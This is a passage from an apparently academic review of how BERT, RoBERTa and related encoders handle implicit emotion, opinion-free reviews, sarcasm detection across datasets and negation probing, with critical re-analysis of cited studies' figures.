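Shortcuts learned in fine-tuning are a natural explanation for RoBERTa's results, because it was trained on the same comments as BERT. They can't explain ChatGPT's results in the same way, because it received no GoEmotions examples in this test. ChatGPT might rely on emotion words for other reasons, or the reworded comments might no longer express the gold emotion clearly. Sosea and Caragea don't name the version of ChatGPT they tested, and newer generative models may do better. They also found that adding reworded examples to the training data helped the encoders only a little.

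Human accuracy would help decide between these possibilities, but the paper doesn't report it. The researchers had outside annotators check whether the original and reworded texts had the same meaning and emotion, using 175 pairs from each dataset. Agreement with the students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was 0.75. This is good evidence that the rewording was not careless about meaning. But a checker who has just read "I am just broken" knows how the writer feels and will easily find sadness in "pick up my old habits". A better test would show new readers only the reworded text and ask them to choose an emotion. If they usually chose the gold label, ChatGPT's score of 0.17 would be a serious failure of understanding. If they chose it only a third of the time, much of the fall in ChatGPT's score would be due to missing evidence.

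Doubtful labels are also a problem. Wrong gold labels are concentrated among a model's errors, and the 1,322 comments that BERT originally misclassified make up 43 per cent of every version of the test set.

Explicit comments can also be compared with the rest in their original wording. Of the 1,745 comments that BERT classified correctly, 886 were explicit, which Sosea and Caragea report is twice the number of explicit comments among its errors. BERT was therefore wrong about roughly a third of the explicit comments and half of the rest. Emotion words clearly help, but much less than the fall from 0.59 to 0.05 suggests.

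BERT also correctly classified nearly half of the comments that had no word linked to the gold emotion. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that models frequently "rely blindly" on such words, although some of these comments probably contained other obvious cues, because a dictionary of eight emotions may miss slang such as "lol". The reworded texts also had fewer explicit emotion words than the comments BERT originally misclassified, with an average of 0.33 after four attempts, compared with 0.62.

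### Stories written without emotion words

An encoder can misclassify a plain description of an event even when the text is unedited. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) describes a RoBERTa classifier that misclassified "His toenails were massive", which described something that had disgusted the writer. It classified the sentence correctly when also given the writer's appraisal of the event.

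*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) tests this kind of inference with 192 short third-person stories, 24 for each of eight strong emotions. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote the stories for this test and avoided any word that names the emotion or is close to it. In one story about rage, a man has found that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed six withdrawals. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again.

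Each vignette has a neutral version with the same people, objects and setting. In this vignette's neutral version, the fund has grown by four per cent, the brother co-signed the original account, and the man picks up his phone to check the balance. The two versions are 82 and 81 words long. This is a much tighter control than back-translation, because it shows whether a classifier responds to what happened or only to a story about money and family.

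Keeman gave both sets to a classifier based on DistilRoBERTa, a compact version of RoBERTa. On average, it gave the emotional vignettes a 0.44 probability of being emotional and the neutral versions 0.24. Another 48 vignettes describing milder versions of similar situations averaged 0.29. But the classifier identified the right emotion for only 10 of the 192 emotional vignettes (5.2 per cent). On a comparison set of texts with emotion words, its accuracy was 82.5 per cent. Keeman concludes that the classifier can detect that a situation is emotional but can't identify which emotion it is.

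The evidence for detection is weaker than it seems, because removing emotion words doesn't remove words for bad events. Keeman also scored the texts with VADER, a sentiment tool based mainly on a list of positive and negative words. The list contains words like "death" and "died", which occur in the vignettes about medical failures. Keeman reports a Mann–Whitney test for each tool, and the test statistic shows how often a randomly chosen emotional vignette scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one:

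$$\frac{U}{192 \times 192}$$

For the DistilRoBERTa classifier, $U$ is 27,032, so it rated the emotional vignette as more emotional in 73 per cent of such comparisons. For VADER, $U$ is 11,500.5, so it rated the emotional vignette as more negative in 69 per cent. VADER, which relies on a word list, therefore separated the two sets nearly as well as the transformer did. The classifier may have inferred that the brother stole the money, but it could have got a similar result by responding to words like "withdrawal" and "violations".

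### What the 5.2 per cent measures

Only six of the eight target emotions have an obvious counterpart among the classifier's seven labels. Keeman used the strongest forms of psychologist Robert Plutchik's eight basic emotions, and Keeman's earlier paper, *Whether, Not Which* (2026), lists which form goes with which emotion. The six that match are rage (anger), terror (fear), grief (sadness), loathing (disgust), amazement (surprise) and ecstasy (joy), and the classifier's seventh label is neutral. It has no label for the other two target emotions, admiration and vigilance, which Plutchik links to trust and anticipation respectively.

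*AIPsy-Affect* doesn't state which answers counted as correct for admiration and vigilance, but Keeman must have accepted some label for at least one of them. Otherwise the classifier could have scored at most 75 per cent on the comparison set, which had ten texts for each of the eight emotions, or 78 per cent if its ten neutral texts also counted. It scored 82.5 per cent. The mismatch can't explain the result on the vignettes. Without the 48 vignettes for those two emotions, ten correct answers out of the remaining 144 would still be only 7 per cent.

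The neutral label probably matters more. If the probability of being emotional is the total for the six emotions, the classifier gave emotional vignettes an average probability of 0.56 of being neutral. "Neutral" must then have been its top answer for many of them, and each of those answers counts as an error. Keeman points out that 5.2 per cent is below the 14.3 per cent expected from random guessing among seven labels. But a classifier that called every vignette neutral would score zero, even if it ranked anger second for every vignette about rage. Ranking the six emotions without "neutral" would better test whether the classifier can tell them apart.

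Keeman reports that the emotion probabilities were concentrated on disgust for most of the target emotions, which suggests a general response to unpleasant events. Disgust can't have been the top answer every time, however, because the classifier got only ten vignettes right, and answering "disgust" throughout would have been correct for all 24 vignettes about loathing.

The classifier's training data is another complication. Keeman calls it a GoEmotions classifier, but according to its documentation on Hugging Face (*Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*), its developer combined six datasets. They include tweets, Reddit comments, television dialogue and students' reports of emotional events. The training set had about 15,700 texts, with an equal number for each label. The classifier was right 66 per cent of the time on held-out texts from these sources, so Keeman's comparison set, with its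 explicit emotion words, was easier for it than those texts.

The vignettes also differ from the comparison texts in style, which may account for some of the gap between 5.2 and 82.5 per cent. The vignettes are third-person stories, whereas in the comparison texts people describe events in their own lives, often in phrases like "I was devastated". An easy check would be to add one emotion word to each vignette, for example by having the man pick up the phone "in a fury". If accuracy then rose to about 80 per cent, the missing words would explain nearly all of the gap.

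As with the reworded comments, we don't know how well people would label these stories. Keeman cites vignettes by other psychologists for which readers identified the intended emotion more than 80 per cent of the time, but gives no such figure for these. Most readers would probably recognise anger in the story about the college fund, though some might choose grief at the loss of a brother's trust. Vigilance may be much harder to recognise. One person wrote all the stories and decided which emotion each should convey, so the gold labels have had less independent checking than those in GoEmotions. Keeman's earlier paper reports that probes perfectly separated similar emotional and neutral vignettes in several generative models, which suggests that a classifier's answers may not show everything its underlying model has learned.

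### Reviews that contain no opinion words

Ordinary reviews avoid some of these problems, because nobody wrote or changed them to be difficult. *Learning Implicit Sentiment in Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis with Supervised Contrastive Pre-Training* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses sentences from restaurant and laptop reviews. As in Chifu and Fournier's study, each opinion is about one named thing, called an aspect, and is labelled positive, neutral or negative. "Great food but the service is dreadful" should be labelled positive for the food and negative for the service.

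The researchers separated the test examples that contain an opinion word about the aspect from those that don't. Examples without one made up about a quarter of each test set. One sentence in the paper describes a waiter who "poured water on my hand and walked away", and another describes a bartender who kept pouring champagne from his reserve. Both people pour a drink, but the first sentence implies bad service and the second implies good service. Similarly, a battery life of ten hours is good and one of an hour is bad, though neither number is positive or negative in itself.

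| BERT's accuracy | With opinion words | Without opinion words |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 89.2% | 65.5% |
| Laptops | 81.5% | 69.5% |

The gaps of 24 and 12 percentage points are a more realistic measure of the difficulty than a test designed to defeat BERT, but the two groups differ in more than their opinion words. Neutral statements usually have no opinion word, so most of them should be in the group without opinion words. The restaurant test set has 196 neutral examples and 267 examples without opinion words. If all 196 were among the 267, a program that always answered "neutral" would be right on 73 per cent of that group and beat BERT. The equivalent figure for laptops is 74 per cent. Li and colleagues don't report how many neutral examples are in each group, so we can't tell how often BERT missed a clear complaint and how often it labelled a neutral statement positive or negative.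 Polar facts make this distinction difficult for human annotators too.

BERT's pretraining seems to have made little difference to these examples. A network that used grammatical structure but not BERT scored 65.9 per cent on the restaurant examples without opinion words and 68.9 per cent on the laptop ones, almost the same as BERT. Extra labelled data helped more. Li's team further trained a BERT-based model on sentences from one-star and five-star reviews, about 1.56 million from restaurant reviews and 0.51 million from laptop reviews. Its accuracy on examples without opinion words rose from 63.7 to 72.3 per cent for restaurants and from 68.4 to 77.6 per cent for laptops, while accuracy on the other examples rose by only about two points. In the added data, a sentence saying that a battery lasts one hour is labelled negative if the customer gave one star, so the model can learn what customers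 complain about even when they don't use negative words. This supports the idea that some failures on implicit feeling come from a shortage of examples.

The same paper includes a test that leaves the opinion words in. It uses reviews that other researchers had altered to check whether a model could separate the opinion about the named aspect from opinions about other things. On the altered reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 83 to 55 per cent for restaurants and from 78 to 51 per cent for laptops. Missing context and faint evidence are unlikely to be the cause, because a sentence that praises the food and condemns the service states both opinions openly. The shortcut explanation fits these errors better, since a classifier that responds to "great" without connecting it to the food will sometimes label the opinion of the service as positive too.

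## Sarcasm detection across labelling methods and datasets

Like the altered reviews, "Great, the build is broken again" contains an opinion word that suggests the wrong sentiment. Researchers have mostly studied such remarks through sarcasm detection, a narrower task in which a model only decides whether a text is sarcastic. Scores range from chance to nearly perfect, and much of that variation comes from how researchers collected their texts.

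*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2020) distinguishes intended sarcasm, where the writer means to be sarcastic, from perceived sarcasm, where a reader thinks the writer is being sarcastic. A remark can be either without being the other. Each method of collecting data captures a different mixture of the two.

### How researchers collect sarcasm

The cheapest method relies on tags that writers add themselves, such as "#sarcasm" on Twitter or "/s" on Reddit. *Computational Sarcasm Analysis on Social Media* (Kader, Nujat and colleagues, 2022) describes a Reddit collection of 1.3 million sarcastic posts, far more than anyone could label by hand. But people have most reason to add a tag when readers might otherwise take them literally, so tagged sarcasm may be less obvious than most sarcasm. The method also mislabels remarks about sarcasm ("#sarcasm annoys me!") as sarcastic and all untagged sarcasm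 as sincere. Oprea and Magdy checked 1,832 tweets that annotators had read with the tags removed. The annotators saw no sarcasm in 486 of the 831 tagged tweets (58 per cent).

The choice of non-sarcastic examples can matter just as much. Shmueli, Ku and Ray (2020), in *Reactive Supervision*, fine-tuned BERT on a well-known hashtag dataset and reached 86.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.3 per cent on their own data. In the hashtag dataset, the sarcastic tweets came from all over the world and the non-sarcastic ones from users near Prague. When the researchers combined their own sarcastic tweets with the Prague tweets, accuracy rose to 89.4 per cent. BERT had apparently learned a shortcut, recognising where tweets came from.

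Annotators can also label the texts. This favours sarcasm that strangers can recognise, and the labels depend on who the annotators are. In a study that Oprea and Magdy cite, Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already labelled, and annotators of different nationalities disagreed more than annotators of the same nationality.

Writers can also label their own posts. This records their intention most directly, but it favours posts that they remember as sarcastic and are willing to show a researcher.

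Shmueli and colleagues instead used replies that reveal sarcasm. They searched Twitter for the phrase "being sarcastic" and traced each conversation back to the tweet the reply described. A reply such as "I was only being sarcastic lol" identifies an earlier tweet by the same person as intended sarcasm, while "She was just being sarcastic!" identifies somebody else's tweet as perceived sarcasm. A program discarded conversations where it couldn't identify which tweet the reply referred to. In 48 days this produced 15,000 sarcastic tweets, and a manual check of 600 found that at least 97 per cent of each type were correctly identified.

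People mostly explain that they were being sarcastic when somebody has misunderstood them. Of the 10,300 tweets with intended sarcasm in the dataset, 9,065 come with a reply from a person who seemed unaware of the sarcasm. Sarcasm that people missed should also be difficult for BERT, so its accuracy of 70.3 per cent may underestimate how well it would do on ordinary sarcasm.

### What writers meant and what readers saw

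For the iSarcasm dataset, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted. The users explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it sincerely. A linguist then removed tweets with unclear explanations, which left 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets. None contained the hashtags that earlier studies had searched for.

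One of the sarcastic tweets begins "Thank @user for being so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings!" According to the explanation, the person signing books had embarrassed the tweeter in front of a large audience. A delighted fan could have posted the same sentence, so someone who read only the tweet couldn't be sure it was sarcastic.

Three annotators labelled each of 459 test tweets as sarcastic or not, and the majority vote set the label. The majority identified 61 of the 87 tweets that their writers had meant sarcastically, but also labelled as sarcastic 50 of the 372 that were not meant that way, for an F1 of 0.616 on the sarcastic class. Oprea and Magdy conclude that annotators' labels are a poor substitute for writers' own.

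Detectors did much worse. The best one, a network that compares pairs of words to find incongruity, scored 0.364, down from 0.874 on a hashtag dataset. None of the detectors tested was a pretrained transformer.

Part of the fall in F1 comes from the smaller share of sarcastic texts in iSarcasm. A classifier that labels every text sarcastic has an F1 of 0.67 when half of the texts are sarcastic, but only about 0.3 on iSarcasm, where fewer than one in five are. The best detector found 79 per cent of the sarcastic tweets with a precision of 0.236, so it must also have flagged more than half of the non-sarcastic ones. With the same error rates on a balanced test set, its F1 would have been about 0.66, well above the 0.364 it scored on iSarcasm but no better than labelling every text sarcastic.

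### The SemEval-2022 competition

*SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition on intended sarcasm, part of the annual SemEval series in language processing. The English training data had 867 sarcastic and 2,601 non-sarcastic tweets. The test set had 200 sarcastic texts and 1,200 others, so a program that always answered "sarcastic" would have scored 0.25. The organisers' fine-tuned BERT baseline scored 0.348, and 15 of the 43 teams scored below 0.25.

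The winning system, which scored 0.605, combined the large versions of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and a multilingual RoBERTa, and also trained on other sarcasm datasets. Encoders can therefore score much higher on intended sarcasm than the older networks' 0.364, although the two test sets differ. For the 2022 test set, the organisers asked people to write new sarcastic texts, much as they did for their Arabic data. They suspect that sarcasm written on request is more obvious. The mismatch between training tweets and test texts may also have lowered BERT's score.

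In another part of the competition, systems received a sarcastic text along with its writer's sincere version and had to pick the sarcastic one. BERT was right 76.5 per cent of the time and the best system 87 per cent. Because both versions are about the same thing, systems can't use the topic to tell them apart. But sincere versions written for a researcher tend to be plain statements like "I dislike people who follow me, only to unfollow me", and a model could recognise that style without detecting any sarcasm.

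Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, then had five people label each test text. On the pairs, the majority vote was right 97 per cent of the time. On single texts it had an F1 of 0.613, almost the same as the winning system's 0.605, while individual annotators averaged 0.523. But people and the system made different mistakes:

| | Sarcastic texts | Non-sarcastic texts |
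|---|---|---|
| Both right | 119 | 989 |
| Only people right | 42 | 47 |
| Only the system right | 9 | 116 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 48 |

People identified 161 of the 200 sarcastic texts, and the system identified 128. People also mislabelled more non-sarcastic texts as sarcastic (164 against 95), which is why the F1 scores are close.

The 42 sarcastic texts that only people recognised are the most informative, because people also had only the text, so missing context can't explain the system's errors. For example, recognising the sarcasm in "Politicians are so honest it melts my heart" requires knowing what people generally think of politicians, but nothing about the writer. The system may have missed some of the 42 because its threshold was stricter, since it called far fewer texts sarcastic than people did. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also mislabelled more non-sarcastic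 texts.

Missing context more naturally explains the 30 sarcastic texts that people and the system both missed, such as "Biden is a great President like none other we have had". Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one text labelled non-sarcastic, the writer reports losing a follower after being unwell and adds "Dontcha love Twitter". People and the system both classified it as sarcastic, and most readers would probably agree.

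### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A detector that had learned to recognise sarcasm in general should also work on texts from a different source. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, tested this with four datasets:

- Sarcasm Corpus V2 has 9,386 posts from online debate sites, labelled by annotators. Much of the sarcasm is aggressive.
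- MUStARD has 690 scenes from television comedies such as *Friends*. Annotators labelled the videos, but the models received only the transcripts.
- iSarcasmEval is the dataset from the 2022 competition, with writers' own labels. Its sarcasm is often self-deprecating.
- The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus (CSC), which the researchers made for this study, has 7,040 replies to imagined situations.

For CSC, 188 people read descriptions of a friend or colleague called Steve and typed what they would say to him. In one, Steve gives them a watering can for their birthday although they have no plants, and one participant replied, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." Nobody asked the participants to be sarcastic, and they rated how sarcastic each reply was, from 1 to 6, only after writing them all. Other people then rated the same replies, so each has both a writer's label and a third-party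 label.

Jang and Frassinelli fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a multilingual DeBERTa on equal numbers of sarcastic and non-sarcastic texts. They averaged the results over five data splits and four random starting points. In each cell below, the first figure is the F-score on held-out texts from the training dataset, and the range covers the scores on the other datasets. Models trained on CSC and MUStARD received the situation or preceding dialogue as well as the reply.

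| Trained on | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 | 0.77; 0.39–0.46 | 0.80; 0.39–0.54 | 0.78; 0.37–0.53 |
| CSC, third-party labels | 0.73; 0.51–0.57 | 0.72; 0.54–0.57 | 0.72; 0.52–0.56 |
| CSC, writers' labels | 0.68; 0.42–0.56 | 0.68; 0.48–0.59 | 0.67; 0.44–0.57 |
| MUStARD | 0.63; 0.39–0.51 | 0.44; 0.35–0.39 | 0.44; 0.37–0.45 |
| iSarcasmEval | 0.59; 0.44–0.59 | 0.42; 0.35–0.44 | 0.41; 0.34–0.50 |

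Random guessing would score about 0.50 on balanced data. RoBERTa learned the debate posts well, but on every other dataset it scored around chance or worse. Models trained on CSC did transfer best, as Jang and Frassinelli emphasise, but even these rarely scored more than a few points above chance.

The low scores for RoBERTa and DeBERTa on MUStARD and iSarcasmEval are probably due to too little training. Training made two passes over 64 per cent of each dataset, in batches of 64 texts. That gives only about 14 weight updates for MUStARD, compared with about 188 for Sarcasm Corpus V2. If the F-score is an average over both classes, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.33, and several of these results are close to that. If a model hasn't learned the dataset it was trained on, its scores on other datasets can't show whether sarcasm detection transfers. The results for Sarcasm Corpus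 V2 and CSC don't have this problem.

### Why third-party labels are easier to learn

CSC allows a fair comparison between writers' own labels and third-party labels because both apply to the same replies. All three models scored 3 to 5 points higher when trained and tested on third-party labels than on the writers' own. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that a language model resembles an outside observer, who must rely on visible cues without access to the speaker's motives.

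That is plausible, but the third-party labels had other advantages. Each combined ratings from four to six people, which evens out individual quirks, whereas a writer's label is a single judgement. There were also about 8 per cent more training examples with third-party labels. Comparing the writer's rating with that of one randomly chosen observer would separate the effect of the observer's point of view from the benefit of averaging.

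Adding the situation to the reply helped surprisingly little, raising scores on CSC by 1 to 3 points and making almost no difference on MUStARD. When Shmueli and colleagues tested a recurrent network, adding the tweet that had prompted the sarcasm raised accuracy from 71.2 to 71.4 per cent. Adding the later reply from the person who had missed the sarcasm raised it to 74.8 per cent, but a classifier can use that reply only after it has been posted.

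These results are evidence against the simplest version of the missing-context explanation, that a model only needs to see more of the conversation. Context may still be relevant. The models may not have learned to use it from a few thousand examples, and Jang and Frassinelli note that simply joining the context to the reply may have been a poor way to supply it.

### Why transfer fails

To find out what BERT had learned from each dataset, Jang and Frassinelli compared the sarcastic texts that only the model trained on the same dataset had recognised with those that only models trained on other datasets had recognised. They counted words in 17 categories, such as anger, family and agreement.

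Some sarcastic texts were detected only by the model trained on the same dataset. In the debate posts, these texts contained more angry words, swearing and internet slang. In MUStARD, they contained more words about family and achievement, which the researchers suspect reflects the plots of *The Big Bang Theory*. In CSC, they contained more words of agreement, and more religious words from phrases like "oh my god". iSarcasmEval had no such texts to analyse.

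Jang and Frassinelli conclude that sarcasm comes in different styles, from insults between strangers to teasing between friends, and that no single dataset represents them all. The same word counts also fit the shortcut explanation. Anger is common in hostile sarcasm, but a model that treats anger as a sign of sarcasm has learned a pattern from debate forums that fails in friendly conversation. These explanations are compatible, and the study has no human comparison to show how much each contributes. If people trained on examples from one dataset could easily recognise sarcasm in the others, differences in style would be a weak explanation for the models' errors.

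A BERT model trained on all the datasets together had an average F-score of 0.71. The researchers regard this as a failure because models trained only on Sarcasm Corpus V2 or CSC scored higher on their own test texts. But the four separately trained BERT models averaged 0.68, counting CSC once, with third-party labels and context. One BERT model may therefore be able to handle several styles about as well as four specialised ones if it has been trained on examples of each.

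### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments with fine-tuned encoders mostly confirm the problem. In *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (2025), RoBERTa scored 0.78 on iSarcasm after training on it. This supports the suspicion that the 0.42 in the 2024 study was due to its short training, although the two studies may have prepared the data differently. RoBERTa still transferred poorly, scoring from 0.43 to 0.58 on five other sets of ironic texts. BERT scored from 0.48 to 0.65 and did best on hyperbole, where exaggerated wording may provide a cue that carries over from tweets.

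*SEVADE* (2025) trained models on debate posts and tested them on tweets from an earlier SemEval competition. Its system, in which several language-model agents analyse a text before a classifier labels it, scored 0.67. This was more than 27 per cent higher than RoBERTa, so RoBERTa scored at most about 0.53.

Scores on a single dataset can be much higher. A RoBERTa-based model in *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection* (2025) had an F1 of 98.4 per cent on a Twitter dataset and 83.6 per cent on dialogues from Sarcasm Corpus V2. People often disagree about sarcasm, so a score of 98 per cent is a reason to check the dataset for a problem like the one in the Prague tweets.

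Scores for detecting intended sarcasm were very low in the first tests, but better encoders and more training data have raised them considerably. Transferring from one source to another is still difficult, at least for encoders fine-tuned on a single dataset. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) cites a survey of a decade of research that also identified changes of source as a persistent obstacle.

### Detecting sarcasm and getting the feeling right

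Detecting sarcasm, even perfectly, does not identify the emotion behind it. The teasing in CSC and the insults in debate forums both count as sarcastic, but the teasing may express affection and the insults contempt. A classifier can also label the sentiment of a sarcastic sentence correctly without detecting the sarcasm, for example by labelling "Great, the build is broken again" negative because of the word "broken".

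Reversing a sentiment classifier's answer whenever a detector finds sarcasm can lower accuracy. Suppose a classifier with two labels correctly classifies 90 per cent of non-sarcastic texts and 30 per cent of sarcastic ones. On the 1,400 texts from the 2022 competition, it would get 1,140 right, or 81.4 per cent. Now suppose it reverses its answer whenever the competition's winning system detects sarcasm, and that the classifier and the detector make their errors independently. It gains about 51 correct answers on the 128 sarcastic texts that the detector found but loses 76 on the 95 false alarms, so accuracy falls to 79.7 per cent. Reversal would help if sarcasm were more common or the detector more precise.

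Reversing the literal meaning also misreads many sarcastic texts. The linguist who sorted the iSarcasm tweets classed 64 as overstatements and 12 as understatements. In one overstatement, the writer calls running into old classmates at a vape shop "the worst part about quitting cigarettes". The writer is exaggerating a small embarrassment, but reversing the literal meaning would turn it into a pleasure.

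A SemEval competition in 2015 measured the feeling directly. Systems had to score ironic, sarcastic and metaphorical tweets from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The organisers compared the predictions $p_i$ with the gold scores $g_i$ using the mean squared error and the cosine similarity:

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}$$

Potamias, Siolas and Stafylopatis (2020), in *A Transformer-based approach to Irony and Sarcasm detection*, later tried transformers on the same data.

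| System | Cosine similarity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ClaC, a leading entry in 2015 | 0.76 | 2.12 |
| BERT | 0.79 | 1.54 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| RoBERTa with a recurrent layer | 0.81 | 1.45 |

RoBERTa's typical error, the square root of 1.55, is about 1.2 points on the 11-point scale, compared with 1.5 for ClaC. This was a real improvement, but cosine similarity may overstate how well all the systems perform. If the gold scores averaged −2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a program that answered −2 every time would have a cosine similarity of 0.80 and a mean squared error of 2.25. Sarcastic tweets are mostly negative, so a model can do fairly well by learning that a sarcastic tone usually means moderate displeasure. The results also combine several kinds of figurative language and include no literal tweets for comparison.

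The most useful evidence compares the same sentiment classifier's accuracy on sarcastic and non-sarcastic texts. Abu Farha and colleagues cite two studies that did this, one of English tweets from 2014 and one of Arabic tweets from 2021. Both found significantly lower accuracy on sarcastic tweets. The English study predates pretrained transformers.

Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) provide more recent but less direct evidence in *BESSTIE*. They had native speakers label Australian, British and Indian Reddit comments for both sentiment and sarcasm, then fine-tuned six encoders and three generative models on each task. The scores below are averages over all nine models.

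| Variety of English | Share of comments that are sarcastic | F1, sentiment | F1, sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 42% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| British | 22% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Indian | 13% | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Sarcasm was harder than sentiment for every variety. BERT averaged 0.80 on sentiment and 0.60 on sarcasm, and RoBERTa averaged 0.79 and 0.55. Sarcasm does not appear to be the main cause of sentiment errors, because the Indian comments had the lowest sentiment score but contain the least sarcasm, while the Australian comments contain by far the most. Dialect and language mixing probably matter more in the Indian comments. Srirag and colleagues sampled 90 errors that one of the generative models made on Indian texts, and counted 97 dialect features but only three texts that needed more context.

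Sarcasm may also lower sentiment classification scores less than expected, because at least two-thirds of the comments in each variety are negative. A model that leans towards "negative" on Reddit will classify most sarcastic complaints correctly whether or not it recognises the sarcasm. The same model would do worse on sarcastic praise in a collection of mostly positive reviews, but the reviews in this dataset contain little sarcasm. Every comment has both a sentiment and a sarcasm label, so researchers could directly compare sentiment accuracy on sarcastic and non-sarcastic comments.

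*SarcasTraps* (2026) makes such a comparison for a related task, detecting hate speech in Turkish. On non-sarcastic texts, four encoder set-ups had average F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.83. All four did worse on sarcastic texts, mainly because they missed hateful ones. The researchers trained each set-up five times with different random seeds, and all 20 runs classified the same 23 hateful sarcastic texts as harmless, so chance in training can't explain those errors. Hate speech isn't an emotion label, but a classifier that reads mock praise of a group literally would probably also get the writer's feelings wrong.

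## Probing for negation, inference, metaphor and emotion

When a classifier classifies mock praise as sincere, the encoder may contain no information about the mockery, or it may contain information that the output layer doesn't use. Researchers have two main ways to find out which. They can give the pretrained model a sentence with a blank and see which words it predicts, or they can train a probe on its internal vectors.

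### Filling in the blank

Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, had BERT predict the last word of sentences taken from experiments on human language processing. The model was not fine-tuned, so the results reflect what it learned in pretraining.

One set of 34 short texts requires everyday knowledge and pragmatic inference. In one, a man can't get the red colour off his face after a woman kisses him, so he asks her "to stop wearing that [blank]". The request alone could refer to a hat or a perfume, so a reader needs the kiss and the colour to infer "lipstick". On average, 74 per cent of people gave the expected word.

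| | BERT, base | BERT, large |
|---|---|---|
| Expected word is the top prediction | 23.5% | 35.3% |
| Expected word is in the top five | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Top five, with the first sentence's words shuffled | 36.1% | 39.2% |
| Top five, with only the last two words of the second sentence | 35.3% | 32.4% |
| Top five, with both changes | 22.1% | 21.3% |

Shuffling or cutting the text lowered the scores, so BERT was using word order and the more distant words. But even after both changes, the expected word stayed among BERT's top five predictions for about a fifth of the texts. Ettinger notes that many of the texts where it stayed in the top five after a change contained a word that gave away the answer, such as "touchdown" for football or "checkmate" for chess.

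The harder texts have no such word. In one test item, Pablo wants to cut lumber for shelves and asks to borrow something from his neighbour. The large BERT's top five predictions for the missing word were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment". People borrow some of these, but none of them cuts wood. A reader who infers irritation from "Forty minutes on hold so far" reasons in a similar way, from a situation to what somebody in it would want.

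BERT did better when it only had to rank three words. The large version gave the correct word, such as "lipstick", a higher probability than two wrong words, such as "mascara" and "bracelet", in 79.4 per cent of the texts, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. All these figures are imprecise because there are so few texts. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 52.9 per cent figure, for example, is about 37 to 69 per cent.

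The result on negation is better known. Ettinger used 18 nouns in sentences like "A robin is a [blank]" and "A robin is not a [blank]", and compared the probabilities of a matching category ("bird") and a wrong one ("tree"). Both versions of BERT gave the matching category the higher probability every time, so they were right on all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negated ones.

The 0 per cent score is weaker evidence that models can't represent negation than it appears. Pretraining teaches a model to predict likely words, which aren't always true. People rarely write "A robin is not a tree", because nobody thinks it is one. They mostly deny things that somebody might believe, as in "A whale is not a fish". A model could therefore represent "not" well and still give "bird" a higher probability than "tree" after "A robin is not a".

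Ettinger's other sentences support this reading. They include things people might actually say, such as that quitting smoking "isn't very [blank]". On these, the large BERT favoured the true word in 75 per cent of the affirmative sentences and 100 per cent of the negated ones, though each figure comes from only about eight sentences. Ettinger suspects that such statements are simply more common in the training text. Even here, "not" didn't always change the predictions much. For example, "romantic" was among the top five words both for what a fast food dinner on a first date is and for what it isn't.

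### Later models and larger test sets

Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Life after BERT*, repeated the tests on later models. On the inference texts, RoBERTa's top five predictions included the expected word 70.1 per cent of the time for the base version and 82.4 per cent for the large version. Both versions of BERT had scored 52.9 per cent. Tripling BERT's size therefore did not change its score, but training RoBERTa for longer on ten times as much text apparently improved results considerably. This fits the idea that BERT had seen too few examples, although RoBERTa also differs from BERT in other ways.

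The scores depend heavily on punctuation. Without a full stop after the blank, BERT's score fell from 52.9 to 3 per cent, presumably because written sentences usually end with a punctuation mark and BERT predicted one. RoBERTa's score fell from 70.1 to 47.1 per cent. Some answers marked wrong were also reasonable. After Rosaline announces "Checkmate", many models predicted that she was getting really good at "this" or "it", where the expected word was "chess". Lialin and colleagues judged 79.4 per cent of the predictions of one model, T5, to be plausible, although it scored only 58.8 per cent.

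They report that the large RoBERTa ranked the expected word above both wrong ones in only 29.4 per cent of the texts, which is worse than guessing. This is hard to believe, because the expected word was in the model's top five 82.4 per cent of the time and should have ranked above wrong words such as "mascara" far more often. The comparison may have used the wrong vocabulary entries, since RoBERTa has separate entries for a word with and without a space before it.

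The same problem could affect RoBERTa's negation scores, which were 66.7 per cent on affirmative sentences and 33.3 per cent on negated ones. Even without that problem, the 33.3 per cent wouldn't be evidence that RoBERTa handled "not", because the two scores add up to 100, as they would if "not" had no effect and the model favoured the wrong category for a third of the nouns.

In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) built a negation test set larger than earlier ones. They made 770 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from templates and another 750 with GPT-3, whose output they cleaned by hand. They then measured how often adding "not" to a sentence changed a model's top prediction.

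| Top prediction changes | Original 18 pairs | Template pairs | GPT-3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 16.7% | 53.5% | 35.9% |
| BERT, large | 33.3% | 53.5% | 40.3% |
| RoBERTa, base | 66.7% | 64.4% | 71.5% |
| RoBERTa, large | 50.0% | 64.5% | 69.5% |

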